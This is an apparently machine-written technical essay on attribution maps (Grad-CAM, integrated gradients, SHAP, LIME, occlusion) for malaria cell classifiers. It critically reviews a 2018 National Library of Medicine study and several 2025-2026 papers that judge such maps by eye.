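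An earlier layer has a finer grid, 28 by 28 in VGG-16's previous block. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps got steadily worse at locating a cat at earlier layers, whose filters respond to smaller and simpler patterns. A chromatin dot is a small and simple pattern, so the loss of accuracy might be less severe for blood cells. Computing both maps is worthwhile if the researcher chooses which layer to rely on before seeing which map best covers the parasite.

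Selvaraju and colleagues also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product has fine detail inside the region that Grad-CAM selects. On photographs with two kinds of object, online workers correctly identified the class a map was made for in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. All the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so a crisp outline of a ring in the combined map is weak evidence that the ring's shape mattered to the classifier.

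### Measuring against a baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) proposed integrated gradients, which gives each pixel a share of the change in output from a chosen baseline image to the real one. This method gives credit to the dark dot that gradient saliency misses. Suppose a score rises by 1 as the dot's darkness goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the dot in the image has a darkness of 4. The gradient at 4 is zero. Along the path from 0 to 4, however, the gradient is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.25. Multiplying this average by the total change in darkness, 4, gives the dot a credit of 1, the full rise in the score.

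For an image x, a baseline x′ and an output f, the credit for pixel *i* is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da.

In practice, software blends the two images in small steps, computes the gradient at each step and averages the gradients. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral. The result is easy to check because the credits should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

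Two axioms motivated the method. Sensitivity requires that if an image differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output also differs, that feature receives some credit. Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible image, however they are built. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to explanation methods, notes that gradient saliency and guided backpropagation do not take sensitivity into account.

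Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of such axioms. They also point to counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, which used other sets. The method's reputation for uniqueness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats, is therefore justified only for some sets of axioms. The proofs support the formula but take the baseline as given, and for a blood cell the baseline may be the choice that matters most.

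The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, but this works poorly for malaria because it gives the dark parts of a parasite little weight. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline. Suppose that in one colour channel pale, healthy cytoplasm has a brightness of 0.8 and chromatin 0.3. With a black baseline, the multipliers are 0.8 for the cytoplasm, 0.3 for the chromatin and almost 0 for black haemozoin. With a baseline of uniform cytoplasm colour, they are 0 for the cytoplasm and −0.5 for the chromatin, so credit goes to pixels that differ from healthy cytoplasm. But this baseline gives no credit to the overall tint, which is a possible shortcut. Checking for that shortcut requires a different baseline or a different test.

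SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value shares a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. For each feature *i*, the method considers every set T of the other features, measures how much adding *i* to T changes the output v, and takes a weighted average:

φ_i = Σ_T |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)),

where n is the number of features and |T| is the number in the set. Suppose that an image has just two features, a chromatin dot and a loop of cytoplasm. The output is 0 with neither, 1 with the dot alone, 0 with the loop alone and 4 with both. The dot adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. The loop adds 0 or 3, so its value is 1.5. The values correctly add up to 4, but they no longer show that the network needed the two together, which is the very rule that microscopists use. Sundararajan and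 colleagues admit that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between features either.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many sets of pixels to try, so researchers use approximations. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of classifiers and map methods on malaria cells, used a version based on gradients. It computes integrated gradients from many baselines, drawn from a set of background images, and averages the results:

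φ_i = average over x′ of (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂x_i da.

The map compares the cell being explained with the cells in the background set. If these are uninfected cells from many slides, the comparison is with healthy cells in general, and it includes differences in stain. Using uninfected cells from the same patient removes most of those differences. With either set, the cells don't line up, so a pixel near the edge of one cell may fall outside another, and the outline can receive some credit just because of this mismatch. The images that blend a background cell with the cell being explained also look like double exposures, which the network wasn't trained on.

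### Covering parts of the cell

The occlusion test needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image one at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. For a patch at position (i, j), the map value is

O(i, j) = d(x) − d(x with the patch covered).

A large positive value means that the network's output shifted away from "infected" when the patch was removed. The value measures the effect of a real change to the image, so it is easier to interpret than a gradient.

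The patch size determines the scale of the features the test can find. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on an image of a cat and chose 35 pixels as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. On a cell crop, a 10-pixel patch may leave the rim of a chromatin dot in view, a 35-pixel patch can hide the dot and most of the ring, and a 90-pixel patch covers 16 per cent of the frame.

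The colour used to fill the covered patch can also affect the result. A black square on a pale pink cell is a dark object, and a network that has learned to look for dark objects may count it as evidence of infection. Filling the patch with the colour of the surrounding cytoplasm is safer, though it can still leave a visible edge. The test also underrates evidence that occurs twice. If a cell contains two rings and either is enough for the network to classify the cell as infected, covering one at a time changes the output little and both look unimportant. Since *P. falciparum* infections often produce several rings in one cell, it makes sense to also test covering all of them together.

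LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, covers many parts at once. Software divides the image into segments of similar colour, makes a large number of copies with a random selection of segments hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which segments were visible. With z_nj equal to 1 if segment *j* is visible in copy *n* and 0 if not, it looks for the coefficients β that minimise

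Σ_n π_n · (f_n − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_nj)²,

where f_n is the network's output for copy *n* and π_n gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficient β_j is the segment's score in the map.

Fifty segments can be hidden or shown in about 10¹⁵ combinations, so the map depends on a random sample of them. The random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies, so going from 250 to 1,000 copies roughly halves it. To check whether the sample is large enough, analysts can repeat the calculation with different random seeds and add copies until the leading segments stay the same. More copies can't fix bad segments. If one segment joins a ring to a large area of healthy cytoplasm, both get the same score. If the software fills a hidden segment with that segment's average colour, a segment that closely fits the chromatin dot will still look like a dark purple dot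 when hidden.

### Colour scale and threshold

Most software scales each map so that its largest value gets the brightest colour. A map with a peak of 10 and one with a peak of 0.01 then look equally bright. Using a single scale for all the cells in a figure shows the difference, as does printing each map's largest value beside it.

Rainbow colour scales, such as the common "jet" scale, create apparent borders where the hue changes quickly, even if the values change smoothly. A scale from dark to light avoids these false borders. For signed maps, a scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side keeps the evidence against the class visible.

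A threshold turns a map into a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15 per cent of the maximum, and Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20 per cent. Both groups were drawing boxes around objects that often filled much of a photograph. For a bell-shaped bright spot, the region above 15 per cent of the peak has 2.7 times the area of the region above 50 per cent. The choice of threshold can therefore make the same map fit tightly around the parasite or cover half the cell, so researchers should fix the threshold on validation cells before applying it to test cells.

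### Maps for the uninfected class

A healthy cell contains no object that marks it as healthy, so a correct attribution map for it can be blank. Suppose that a network has one feature map that detects parasites, that its infected score is always 0, and that its uninfected score is 2 − 5a, where *a* is the average of that feature map. In a healthy cell *a* is 0, and the network gives an 88 per cent probability of "uninfected". The feature map is zero everywhere, so CAM and Grad-CAM are blank. Covering a patch of the cell leaves *a* at 0, so the occlusion map is flat. These maps are correct because the uninfected score comes entirely from the constant 2, not from any part of the image. Software that stretches every map to full brightness can turn tiny rounding errors in such a map into a vivid pattern.

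CAM leaves the constant out. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero in their networks because it made almost no difference to accuracy, which is reasonable when there are a thousand classes of everyday object. In a two-class task where one class means the absence of parasites, the constant may supply most of that class's score. A network without a constant has to compute its uninfected score from something present in the image.

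When a map for "uninfected" does light up, the network may be responding to smooth, evenly coloured cytoplasm, which is a sensible sign of health, or to the tint of the healthy donors' slides or the shape of the crop. Any of these could produce a broad glow over the cell, so the map can't distinguish them. Guided backpropagation is a particularly poor choice here because, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* explains, it displays evidence for the presence of features.

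One way to study the effect of a parasite's absence is to compare the healthy cell with a copy that has a parasite pasted in. The change in d measures how much the absence matters. An integrated-gradients map with the altered copy as baseline is of little use, because the two images differ only where the parasite was pasted, so all the attribution must fall there whatever the network has learned.

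A signed map of d is more useful when the network classifies an infected cell as uninfected, because it can distinguish two errors that need different fixes. If the map shows nothing at the parasite, the network probably did not detect it. If the parasite has a positive value but something else in the cell has a larger negative one, the network detected the parasite but gave more weight to the other feature.

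### A pairing for small objects

The table compares the methods on VGG-16 with a 224-pixel crop. The occlusion figure is for a 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time.

| Method | Finest detail | Network runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation | 1 pixel | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| CAM | 16 pixels | 1 forward |
| Grad-CAM | 16 pixels | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
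| Score-CAM | 16 pixels | 513 forward |
| Integrated gradients | 1 pixel | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 1 pixel | 1 forward and backward per sample |
| LIME | 1 segment | 1 forward per copy |
| Occlusion test | the patch | 730 forward |

Grad-CAM and the occlusion test, both applied to d, are a good pair for parasites in cell crops. Grad-CAM needs little compute, so it can be run on every test cell. It should use the deepest layer with at least a 14 by 14 grid and keep the map's negative values. The occlusion test can then cover a random sample of those cells, plus all the cells the network got wrong.

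The main reason to combine the two methods is that they have different weaknesses. Grad-CAM relies on averaged gradients and a coarse grid, but it doesn't alter the image. The occlusion test adds a foreign patch, but it uses no gradients and the patch can be as small as the researcher likes. Neither method can replace the other. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several kinds of map with occlusion maps on 2,510 everyday photographs and found rank correlations of only 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

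Running the occlusion test at two patch sizes gives more information than either size alone. A 48-pixel patch hides a typical ring, and a 16-pixel patch hides little more than its chromatin dot. If covering the dot lowers d almost as much as covering the whole ring, the network relies on the dot, either alone or together with the loop. If only the large patch has much effect, the loop is enough without the dot. A further test covers only the loop. If d barely falls, the dot is enough by itself, and the network might misclassify a stain deposit of the same size and colour as a parasite. At 8-pixel steps, the two sizes take about 1,260 runs per cell, which is practical for a few hundred cells on an ordinary graphics card.

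When the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps disagree, the likely cause depends on which one highlights the region. If a bright Grad-CAM spot has no occlusion effect, the cell may have a second parasite, or the averaged gradient may overestimate the feature's importance. A strong occlusion effect away from any Grad-CAM spot may come from the occluding patch itself, which can usually be checked by repeating the test with another fill colour.

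Integrated gradients with a cytoplasm-coloured baseline is a reasonable third map when pixel-level detail matters. It is less suitable as one of the first two maps because its results can be noisy, as Kanamugire and Djoumessi found on malaria cells with ResNet-18, and because changing the baseline can shift attribution from one part of the cell to another.

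## The 2018 National Library of Medicine study

The use of Grad-CAM together with an occlusion test on malaria classifiers goes back to 2018, when Rajaraman and colleagues applied both to a network they had trained on the NIH cell images. They criticized earlier deep-learning studies of malaria for reporting accuracies without explaining how the networks reached them. After inspecting their own network in five ways, they concluded that it had learned the parasite and not its surroundings. They only briefly discussed four misclassified cells, which are arguably just as informative as those five inspections.

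### A first attempt in 2017

The group had tried a simpler inspection a year earlier. In *Visualizing Deep Learning Activations for Improved Malaria Cell Classification*, Sivaramakrishnan, Antani and Jaeger (2017) trained a small network on 110,000 red-cell images from the same hospital in Chittagong, half showing infected cells. (Sivaramakrishnan is the Rajaraman of the 2018 study, with his names in a different order.) The network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and its input images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so a typical ring was about six pixels wide and its chromatin dot about two. The researchers randomly assigned 70 per cent of the cells to training and 30 per cent to validation, and reported 98.61 per cent accuracy.

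Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues examined feature maps, which don't show how a filter's response affects the class score, and computed no attribution maps. Channel 11 of the first layer was brightest at the parasite, as was channel 40 of the third layer, which stayed dark on an uninfected cell. They concluded that the network had learned to use the parasite's characteristics to separate the classes, although the labels applied only to whole cells.

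Channel 11 is a first-layer filter, which can respond only to something simple, such as a colour or an edge, so a purple stain deposit would probably produce just as bright a response. If such a simple filter is brightest at the parasite, brightness there is weak evidence that a network has learned what a parasite looks like. The 2018 study used the same kind of evidence from a deeper layer, but it added methods that do involve the class score.

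### Six networks, one of them mapped

For the 2018 study, the group trained its six networks from scratch on the NIH cell images, keeping each patient's cells in a single group. Each of the five patient groups had between 5,399 and 5,592 cells, almost evenly divided between the classes. Training took about 24 hours, and the researchers stopped it when accuracy on the validation cells no longer rose. They describe no separate group of patients for this decision, so they probably used the held-out group both to decide when to stop and to score the networks, which would make the scores slightly too high. The best learning rate they report for the five published designs, 0.000001, is outside the range they say they searched, 0.001 to 0.05, so one of those figures is presumably a misprint.

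The table gives the average results over the five groups in per cent, with standard deviations. The last row gives the p-value from a test for any difference among the six networks.

| Network | All cells correct | Infected cells correct | Uninfected cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1 ± 0.7 | 94.6 ± 2.2 | 95.7 ± 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.7 ± 0.8 | 93.1 ± 1.7 | 96.3 ± 2.0 |
| Inception-V3 | 94.6 ± 1.0 | 92.6 ± 2.7 | 96.7 ± 1.5 |
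| Simple network | 94.0 ± 1.0 | 93.1 ± 2.6 | 95.1 ± 3.0 |
| Xception | 93.4 ± 1.3 | 92.6 ± 2.2 | 94.2 ± 3.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.9 ± 3.2 | 86.8 ± 5.5 | 97.2 ± 2.6 |
| p-value | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.483 |

The p-values come from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which pools the 30 results (six networks, five groups), ranks them and compares each network's average rank. If the networks were equally good, each would have an average rank of about 15.5. For accuracy, VGG-16 averaged 22.7 and DenseNet-121 averaged 9.4, but with only five results per network, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 13 times in 100. The networks did not differ significantly on three other performance measures either. Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless wrote that VGG-16 "outperformed the other models under study" and used it for all their maps.

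A non-significant result doesn't show that the networks perform equally well. The Kruskal–Wallis test treats the 30 results as unrelated, but all six networks were tested on the same five groups of patients, and a group with difficult slides would lower all six scores together. A test that compares the networks within each group, such as Friedman's, would have suited the design better and might have detected smaller differences. VGG-16 was a reasonable choice given these figures, and its finer final grid also gives more detailed maps than ResNet-50's.

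Mapping only VGG-16 limits the conclusion, because networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features. Rajaraman and colleagues report no maps for the other five networks. Maps for DenseNet-121 would have been a useful comparison, since it missed 13 per cent of infected cells, against 5 per cent for VGG-16. If its maps had centred on the parasite just as neatly, neat maps would be a poor guide to how well a network detects parasites. Cross-validation also produced five trained copies of VGG-16, and Rajaraman and colleagues do not say which copy produced the maps, or whether the cells in their figures came from patients outside that copy's training data.

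### Colour filters and filter 69

Rajaraman and colleagues first examined the network's filters. They found colour detectors in a random selection from the first layer, and the patterns for the fully connected layers at the other end of the network loosely resembled infected and uninfected cells. They regard smooth filters as a sign of good training and noisy ones as a sign of overfitting. These observations do not show whether the network detects parasites or relies on a shortcut. Giemsa stain marks the parasite by its colour, so a network needs colour filters to find it, but a network that sorted slides by their tint would need them too, and its filters could be just as smooth.

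Next they ran an infected cell through the network and displayed the feature maps of the deepest convolutional layer side by side. Of the 512 filters, filter 69 had the highest value, and its bright area matched the position of the parasites. They repeated this with other cells and found strong responses at the parasites but not on the uninfected cell.

Anyone who searches 512 filters for one that matches the parasite is almost bound to find it. A square drawn around a typical ring takes up about 4 per cent of the image, so about 20 filters would peak inside it even if every filter peaked at a random spot. Rajaraman and colleagues apparently picked filter 69 by its brightness and then compared the position of its peak with the parasite's, which is a fairer test. Even so, a better match than chance would not show that the filter recognises parasites, because a parasite is often the most conspicuous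 object in the cell, and a filter that responds to any strong contrast would also peak there.

A filter that responds strongly may also have little effect on the prediction. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which Rajaraman and colleagues cite for the occlusion test, gives two examples. In a photograph of a car, the strongest filter responded to lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest filter responded to faces, while the output depended most on a dog.

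In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use saliency maps and displays of single neurons as case studies of methods that rely too much on intuition and are hard to prove wrong. A researcher could turn the observation about filter 69 into a testable claim. If the network relies on this filter to detect parasites, setting the filter's output to zero should lower the infected score on most infected cells and barely change it on healthy ones. Rajaraman and colleagues report no such test.

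Rajaraman and colleagues coloured the heat maps of these filter responses with the "jet" scale, showing everything above a threshold in bright red. They chose the threshold "for achieving an appealing visualization effect" and give neither its value nor the results at any other setting. This is another weakness, because a high threshold can make a loose response look precise and remove faint responses from a healthy cell. They describe choosing a threshold this way only for these maps, not for the occlusion or Grad-CAM maps.

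### Covering the parasite

The occlusion test provides stronger evidence because it changes the image and measures the effect on the output. Rajaraman and colleagues moved a mask across infected cells and recorded the network's predicted probability of infection at each mask position. The probability dropped significantly when the mask covered the parasite, and they concluded that the network had located the parasites precisely.

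This test compares masking the parasite with masking healthy parts of the same cell, under the same stain. A network that classified cells only by the slide's tint would respond about equally to a mask of the same size anywhere on the cell. The result is therefore good evidence that the network used something at or near the parasite in the cells that Rajaraman and colleagues tested.

Rajaraman and colleagues do not report the mask's colour, its size or how far it moved at each step. The model could classify a dark mask as a parasite, much as a grey square can be classified as a 0 among the handwritten digits in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022). But that would keep the probability of infection high even when the mask covered the real parasite, so it would tend to hide the drop they found, not create it. The missing size is a bigger problem, because a large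 mask would cover cytoplasm along with the ring, and the drop in probability wouldn't show which of the two mattered.

Plotting the probability can also make the rest of the cell look less important than it is. Suppose a cell's infected score exceeds its uninfected score by 7. Covering the parasite lowers this difference by 9, and covering a patch of cytoplasm elsewhere lowers it by 3.

| Covered area | Infected score minus uninfected score | Probability of infection |
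|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 99.9% |
| Cytoplasm | 4 | 98.2% |
| Parasite | −2 | 11.9% |

The cytoplasm has a third of the parasite's effect on the scores but about a fiftieth of its effect on the probability, so a heat map of the probability would show almost nothing there. A classifier can therefore rely considerably on the rest of the cell even when its probability map shows a single dark spot on the parasite.

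Rajaraman and colleagues tested whether the network uses the "surrounding context". The same question appears in almost the same words in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, where context meant the other contents of a photograph. When a grey square covered a dog's face, for example, the classifier's top answer changed from the breed of dog to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the picture. In a crop of a single cell, the context is only the tint of the cytoplasm, the outline of the crop and occasionally a piece of a neighbouring cell. A small mask leaves most of the tint and outline visible wherever it is placed, so the test reveals little about whether the network uses either.

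### Guided saliency and Grad-CAM

Rajaraman and colleagues replaced the final softmax with a linear output so that the gradient maps would reflect the raw infected score rather than its difference from the uninfected score. They then made guided-backpropagation saliency maps and Grad-CAM maps of infected cells, and both kinds centred on the parasites. From these maps, they concluded that the network had learned task-specific features rather than the context.

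These two kinds of map both come from gradients of the same score in the same network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Guided backpropagation also tends to outline conspicuous objects regardless of what the network has learned. Grad-CAM is better evidence, but its map is too coarse to separate the chromatin dot from the loop, so Rajaraman and colleagues' phrase "precisely localized" is generous.

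The researchers describe a network that averages each feature map before the final layers, so Grad-CAM loses little by averaging the gradients. However, their maps may have come from a different network. Their description has one fully connected layer followed by a logistic output layer, but their figure of learned filters includes three fully connected layers, as in the standard VGG-16, where averaging the gradients could distort the map.

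All the published Grad-CAM examples are of infected cells, so they don't show whether the network detects parasites or responds to any dark purple speck. Maps of the collection's uninfected cells with stain impurities could have helped.

### Four misclassified cells

Rajaraman and colleagues also show four cells that the network misclassified, and they trace all four errors to poor segmentation. Three are infected cells that it missed, and the fourth is the uninfected cell whose crop includes part of an infected neighbour.

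Their companion paper on pre-trained networks indicates how often the software failed to separate cells. Rajaraman and colleagues located the centre of each cell with a filter that responds to round blobs, then fitted a contour to the cell's edge. To check the result, they counted how many of the expert's marks, one per cell, fell inside each outlined region, and treated a region with more than one mark as a failure. Their reported sensitivity of 0.962 implies that this happened in 3.8 per cent of the regions with any marks, or about 1 in 26. Some of these regions may not have entered the published collection, but the count also misses any outline that included the edge of a neighbouring cell but not its mark. The 2020 re-release on IEEE DataPort has a separate folder for bad segmentation, which also suggests that these four crops were not isolated cases.

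The label on each crop records whether the outlined cell is infected, but the error with the infected neighbour suggests that the network learned to call a crop infected if there is a parasite anywhere in it. The two rules agree on nearly all the training images, because a crop normally contains only one cell, so training did little to favour the correct rule. The network's design probably favoured the wrong one, because averaging a feature map over the whole image discards the parasite's position, which the network needs to determine which cell the parasite is in.

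This mistake supports the conclusion that the network responds to parasites. The crop accidentally added a parasite to the image of a healthy cell, and the network classified the cell as infected. If cropping also removed the parasites from the images of the three missed cells, those errors support the same conclusion. That explanation is plausible but not certain, because Rajaraman and colleagues write only that poor segmentation kept the network from capturing the distinguishing features of these cells.

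Another possible explanation for the fourth cell is that the network responded to the crop's outline. A crop that includes part of a second cell has an unusual outline, and if badly cut crops in the training data were more often infected, the network could have learned to use it. A researcher could test this by painting over the neighbour's parasite, leaving the outline unchanged and running the network again. An attribution map of the crop would also help, but Rajaraman and colleagues report neither.

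In a clinic, this error would do limited harm. It would inflate the count of infected cells but would not cause a healthy person to be diagnosed with malaria, because a neighbouring cell can be infected only if the patient is.

Four cells are a small fraction of the roughly 1,350 that VGG-16 misclassified when tested on patients whose cells it had not been trained on, and Rajaraman and colleagues do not report how many of the other errors came from segmentation. The network may have classified some of these cells correctly, with the label being wrong instead. In *Deep Learning Based Automatic Malaria Parasite Detection from Blood Smear* (2020), Fuhad, Tuba and colleagues consulted an expert about suspicious labels in the same collection. They set aside 647 cells labelled infected and 750 labelled uninfected because the labels were wrong or doubtful. That total of 1,397 is slightly more than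 the number of cells VGG-16 misclassified, but the two sets may not overlap much.

With patients mixed, VGG-16 disagreed with only about 300 labels, so it must have reproduced nearly 1,100 of the doubtful ones, right or wrong.

### How far the conclusion holds

Rajaraman and colleagues don't report how many cells they inspected or how they chose the ones in their figures. If ten infected cells picked at random all had maps centred on the parasite, the true share of infected cells with misplaced maps could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 60 cells the limit would fall to 5 per cent, and with 300 to 1 per cent. These limits don't apply to cells picked because they make good illustrations.

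They also judged the match between maps and parasites by eye, without an overlap score, and had no maps from a second model for comparison. They could easily have made some, because they had also trained VGG-16 with patients mixed. Maps of the same cells from both versions would have shown whether the maps differ when accuracy differs by almost four points.

They attribute that difference to variation in stain between patients, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about context. If they are right about the stain, it affects the network's predictions, whether or not through a shortcut. That gave them a specific reason to test the effect of stain before ruling out the surrounding context, and a few heat maps cannot replace that test.

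The best argument for the study's conclusion is that the occlusion test, which alters the image, agreed with Grad-CAM. The two methods have different weaknesses, and their maps correlate only loosely on everyday photographs, so they could have disagreed. Together with the crop that included an infected neighbour, this agreement makes it quite likely that the network responded to parasites in typical infected cells.

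It is less clear whether the network had learned what distinguishes a parasite from other stained objects. Its 95.7 per cent accuracy on uninfected cells, some of which contain stain impurities, suggests it didn't treat every speck as a parasite. A separate error rate for the cells with impurities would be much better evidence, but Rajaraman and colleagues report only the overall figure.

The study is best treated as the founding case for this kind of check. It combined patient-level testing with gradient maps and a test that altered the image. Rajaraman also published notebooks and Matlab code in a repository, *CNN-Visualization-toward-Malaria-Parasite-Detection*, and invited others to use the notebooks with their own models and data. The repository's description doesn't include the mask size or the number of cells either.

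The 2018 study is no longer the state of the art. Its network designs date from 2017 or earlier, and it used the original labels, which two groups have since corrected. Some later work starts from the corrected data. For example, *Improving Malaria diagnosis through interpretable customized CNNs architectures* (2025) describes the 26,161 cells that remained after Fuhad and colleagues removed the doubtful ones. Judging by the 2026 *MalariaNet* preprint, accuracy on new patients has improved only a little, although the preprint and the 2018 study divided the patients differently.

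## Reading maps by eye in later malaria studies

Later studies also judged maps by eye, as the 2018 study had, usually on a handful of cells, and other papers repeat the resulting claims as established. *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings*, a 2026 scoping review, says that a study of customised malaria networks, apparently the 2018 one, demonstrated that the networks focused on parasite structures and not on artefacts, although a few heat maps could not demonstrate this.

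Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use the maps they display to draw conclusions about learned features. In *Improving Malaria diagnosis through interpretable customized CNNs architectures*, Ahamed, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compare three networks of their own design. In *Hybrid Capsule Network for precise and interpretable detection of malaria parasites*, Alawfi (2025) sorts parasites by species and life stage with a capsule network, whose units output vectors instead of single numbers. In *A CNN-Based Malaria Diagnosis from Blood Cell Images*, Abir and Hossain (2025) use a small conventional network. Kunwar and Dangol use ResNet-18.

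| Study | Network, data and accuracy | Split | Maps and cells shown | Claim | Does the display support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahamed and colleagues | Parallel network with soft attention; 26,161 relabelled NIH images; 99.37% | Five folds, no patient grouping described | Feature maps of one cell; Grad-CAM and SHAP for at least two | The maps show why this network beat its two rivals | No. Its lead over one rival was about eight cells in 13,080 |
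| Alawfi | Capsule network; four other collections; 89 to 100% | 66% for training, no patient grouping described | Grad-CAM examples | The maps confirm a focus on parasites | Not beyond the examples, and a focus on parasites would not explain the choice of species |
| Abir and Hossain | Small convolutional network; NIH images; 96% | 82/9/9, no patient grouping described | LIME for two cells, SHAP for two, saliency for one | The maps confirm that the network identified each class correctly | No. The colours largely repeat the prediction |
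| Kunwar and Dangol | ResNet-18 with averaged predictions; NIH images; 97.96% | 160 patients for training, 40 for testing | Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME for three cells | Methods agree on correct cells and diverge on errors | No. The display includes only one error |

### Sharper pictures and better networks

The 99.37 per cent that Kunwar and Dangol cite as earlier work comes from Ahamed and colleagues. It is the correct average of the results from five test sets of 2,616 cells each, but the stated spread of 0.30 points looks too large, since the same results give about 0.2.

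Ahamed and colleagues also report 98.80 per cent on an "external" collection of *P. falciparum* cells. They describe it as coming from 150 infected and 50 healthy people, the same numbers as in the NIH cell images, so it may not be independent of the training data.

Ahamed and colleagues' winning network, SPCNN, uses soft attention, which multiplies each position in the feature maps by a learned weight. The same network without soft attention scored 99.31 per cent and beat SPCNN on one of the five test sets. A third network, with the attention step placed later, scored 99.19 per cent. Ahamed and colleagues write that their maps illustrate "why SPCNN outperformed the others", but a difference of eight cells needs little explanation because another random split could reverse it.

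Their reading of the feature maps doesn't match the accuracies either. For the one infected cell whose maps they print, they describe the plain network's maps as diffuse, the third network's as more refined and the best-performing network's as the most precise, but the plain network was more accurate than the third. Soft attention can also make feature maps look more concentrated by multiplying some positions by small weights, whether or not this improves the prediction.

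The Grad-CAM maps have very little detail. Ahamed and colleagues shrank each cell to 32 by 32 pixels and, by their description, took Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer, which has a 4 by 4 grid in all three networks. Each map therefore has only 16 values, and each grid square is wider than a typical ring. Such a map can show roughly where in the cell a ring is, but not that one network locates the ring more precisely than another.

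After shrinking the images, Ahamed and colleagues applied dilation, which normally replaces each pixel with the brightest one nearby and so shrinks dark objects. A chromatin dot in the shrunken image is about two pixels wide, and dilation over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood would erase it. They don't give the size of the neighbourhood or say whether they inverted the image first, which would make dilation enlarge the dot instead. A reader needs to see the processed image beside the map, because the original photograph may show a dot that the network never received.

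Alawfi also compares networks by their Grad-CAM maps, but for species identification, where a map centred on the parasite is even less informative. Every image in a species test contains a parasite, so a network could highlight it and still choose the wrong species, or choose the right one from the stain. Alawfi reports 100 per cent accuracy on species in the MP-IDB collection. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Malaria I*, count 209 images in it from only 17 patients. If each patient had one species, a network that recognised the slide could identify the species without using the parasite's features. Alawfi doesn't say whether the training and test sets shared patients.

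The 100 per cent score is also hard to interpret because Alawfi reports it on 276 samples, although the study's table lists only 210 full images in the collection. One species accounts for 251 of the 276 samples, so a network that always named that species would score 91 per cent.

Alawfi's tests across collections could have been better evidence than the maps, since they involve new slides. They compare five networks in twelve pairings of training and test collections. The capsule network's accuracy varies from 75 to 88 per cent, but in all twelve pairings it leads ResNet-50 by exactly 5 points, and the other three networks trail ResNet-50 by exactly 3, 6 and 9 points. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such constant gaps, so the table needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

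### Colours that repeat the prediction

Abir and Hossain show an infected cell with a mostly red SHAP map for the infected class and a mostly blue one for the uninfected class. They conclude that SHAP identifies the cell as infected and note that it is infected. They reason the same way about an uninfected cell.

This reasoning is circular. SHAP values add up to the difference between the network's output for this cell and its average output on the background images. If the average output for "infected" is 0.50 and this cell gets 0.98, the values must add up to 0.48, wherever they fall in the image. Positive values therefore outweigh negative ones whenever the output is above average, even when the network is wrong or relies on the edge of the crop. The second map adds little because its colours are roughly the reverse of the first map's.

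The location of the red pixels could be informative, but Abir and Hossain say little about it. They do mention a bright spot in the centre of the saliency map, which they take to be where the network looked for the infection. They don't mark the parasite separately, so a reader has to judge from one picture whether the spot matches it.

Their network misclassified 110 of the 2,481 test cells, but they display only correctly classified cells. They also present the maps as an advantage over earlier studies that had slightly higher accuracy and no maps. But an attribution map can be made for any network, so having one doesn't show that the network is good.

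### Three maps of one misclassified cell

Citing *Trustworthy deep learning for malaria diagnosis using explainable artificial intelligence* by Parveen and colleagues (2025), Kunwar and Dangol begin by objecting, fairly, that malaria studies assess explanations qualitatively from a handful of sample images. Their own display has three cells, which they call representative, but it is still better than most because they separated patients before training and included a classification error.

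The paper's table of predictions implies an accuracy of 97.67 per cent, but the stated 97.96 per cent may still be right. The precision and recall reported with the stated accuracy fit the described test set almost exactly if "uninfected" is the positive class and the network made 107 errors instead of the 122 in the table. The table may therefore come from a different run. On this reading, the recall of 98.15 per cent is the share of uninfected cells that the network labelled correctly, and the share for infected cells is about 97.7 per cent.

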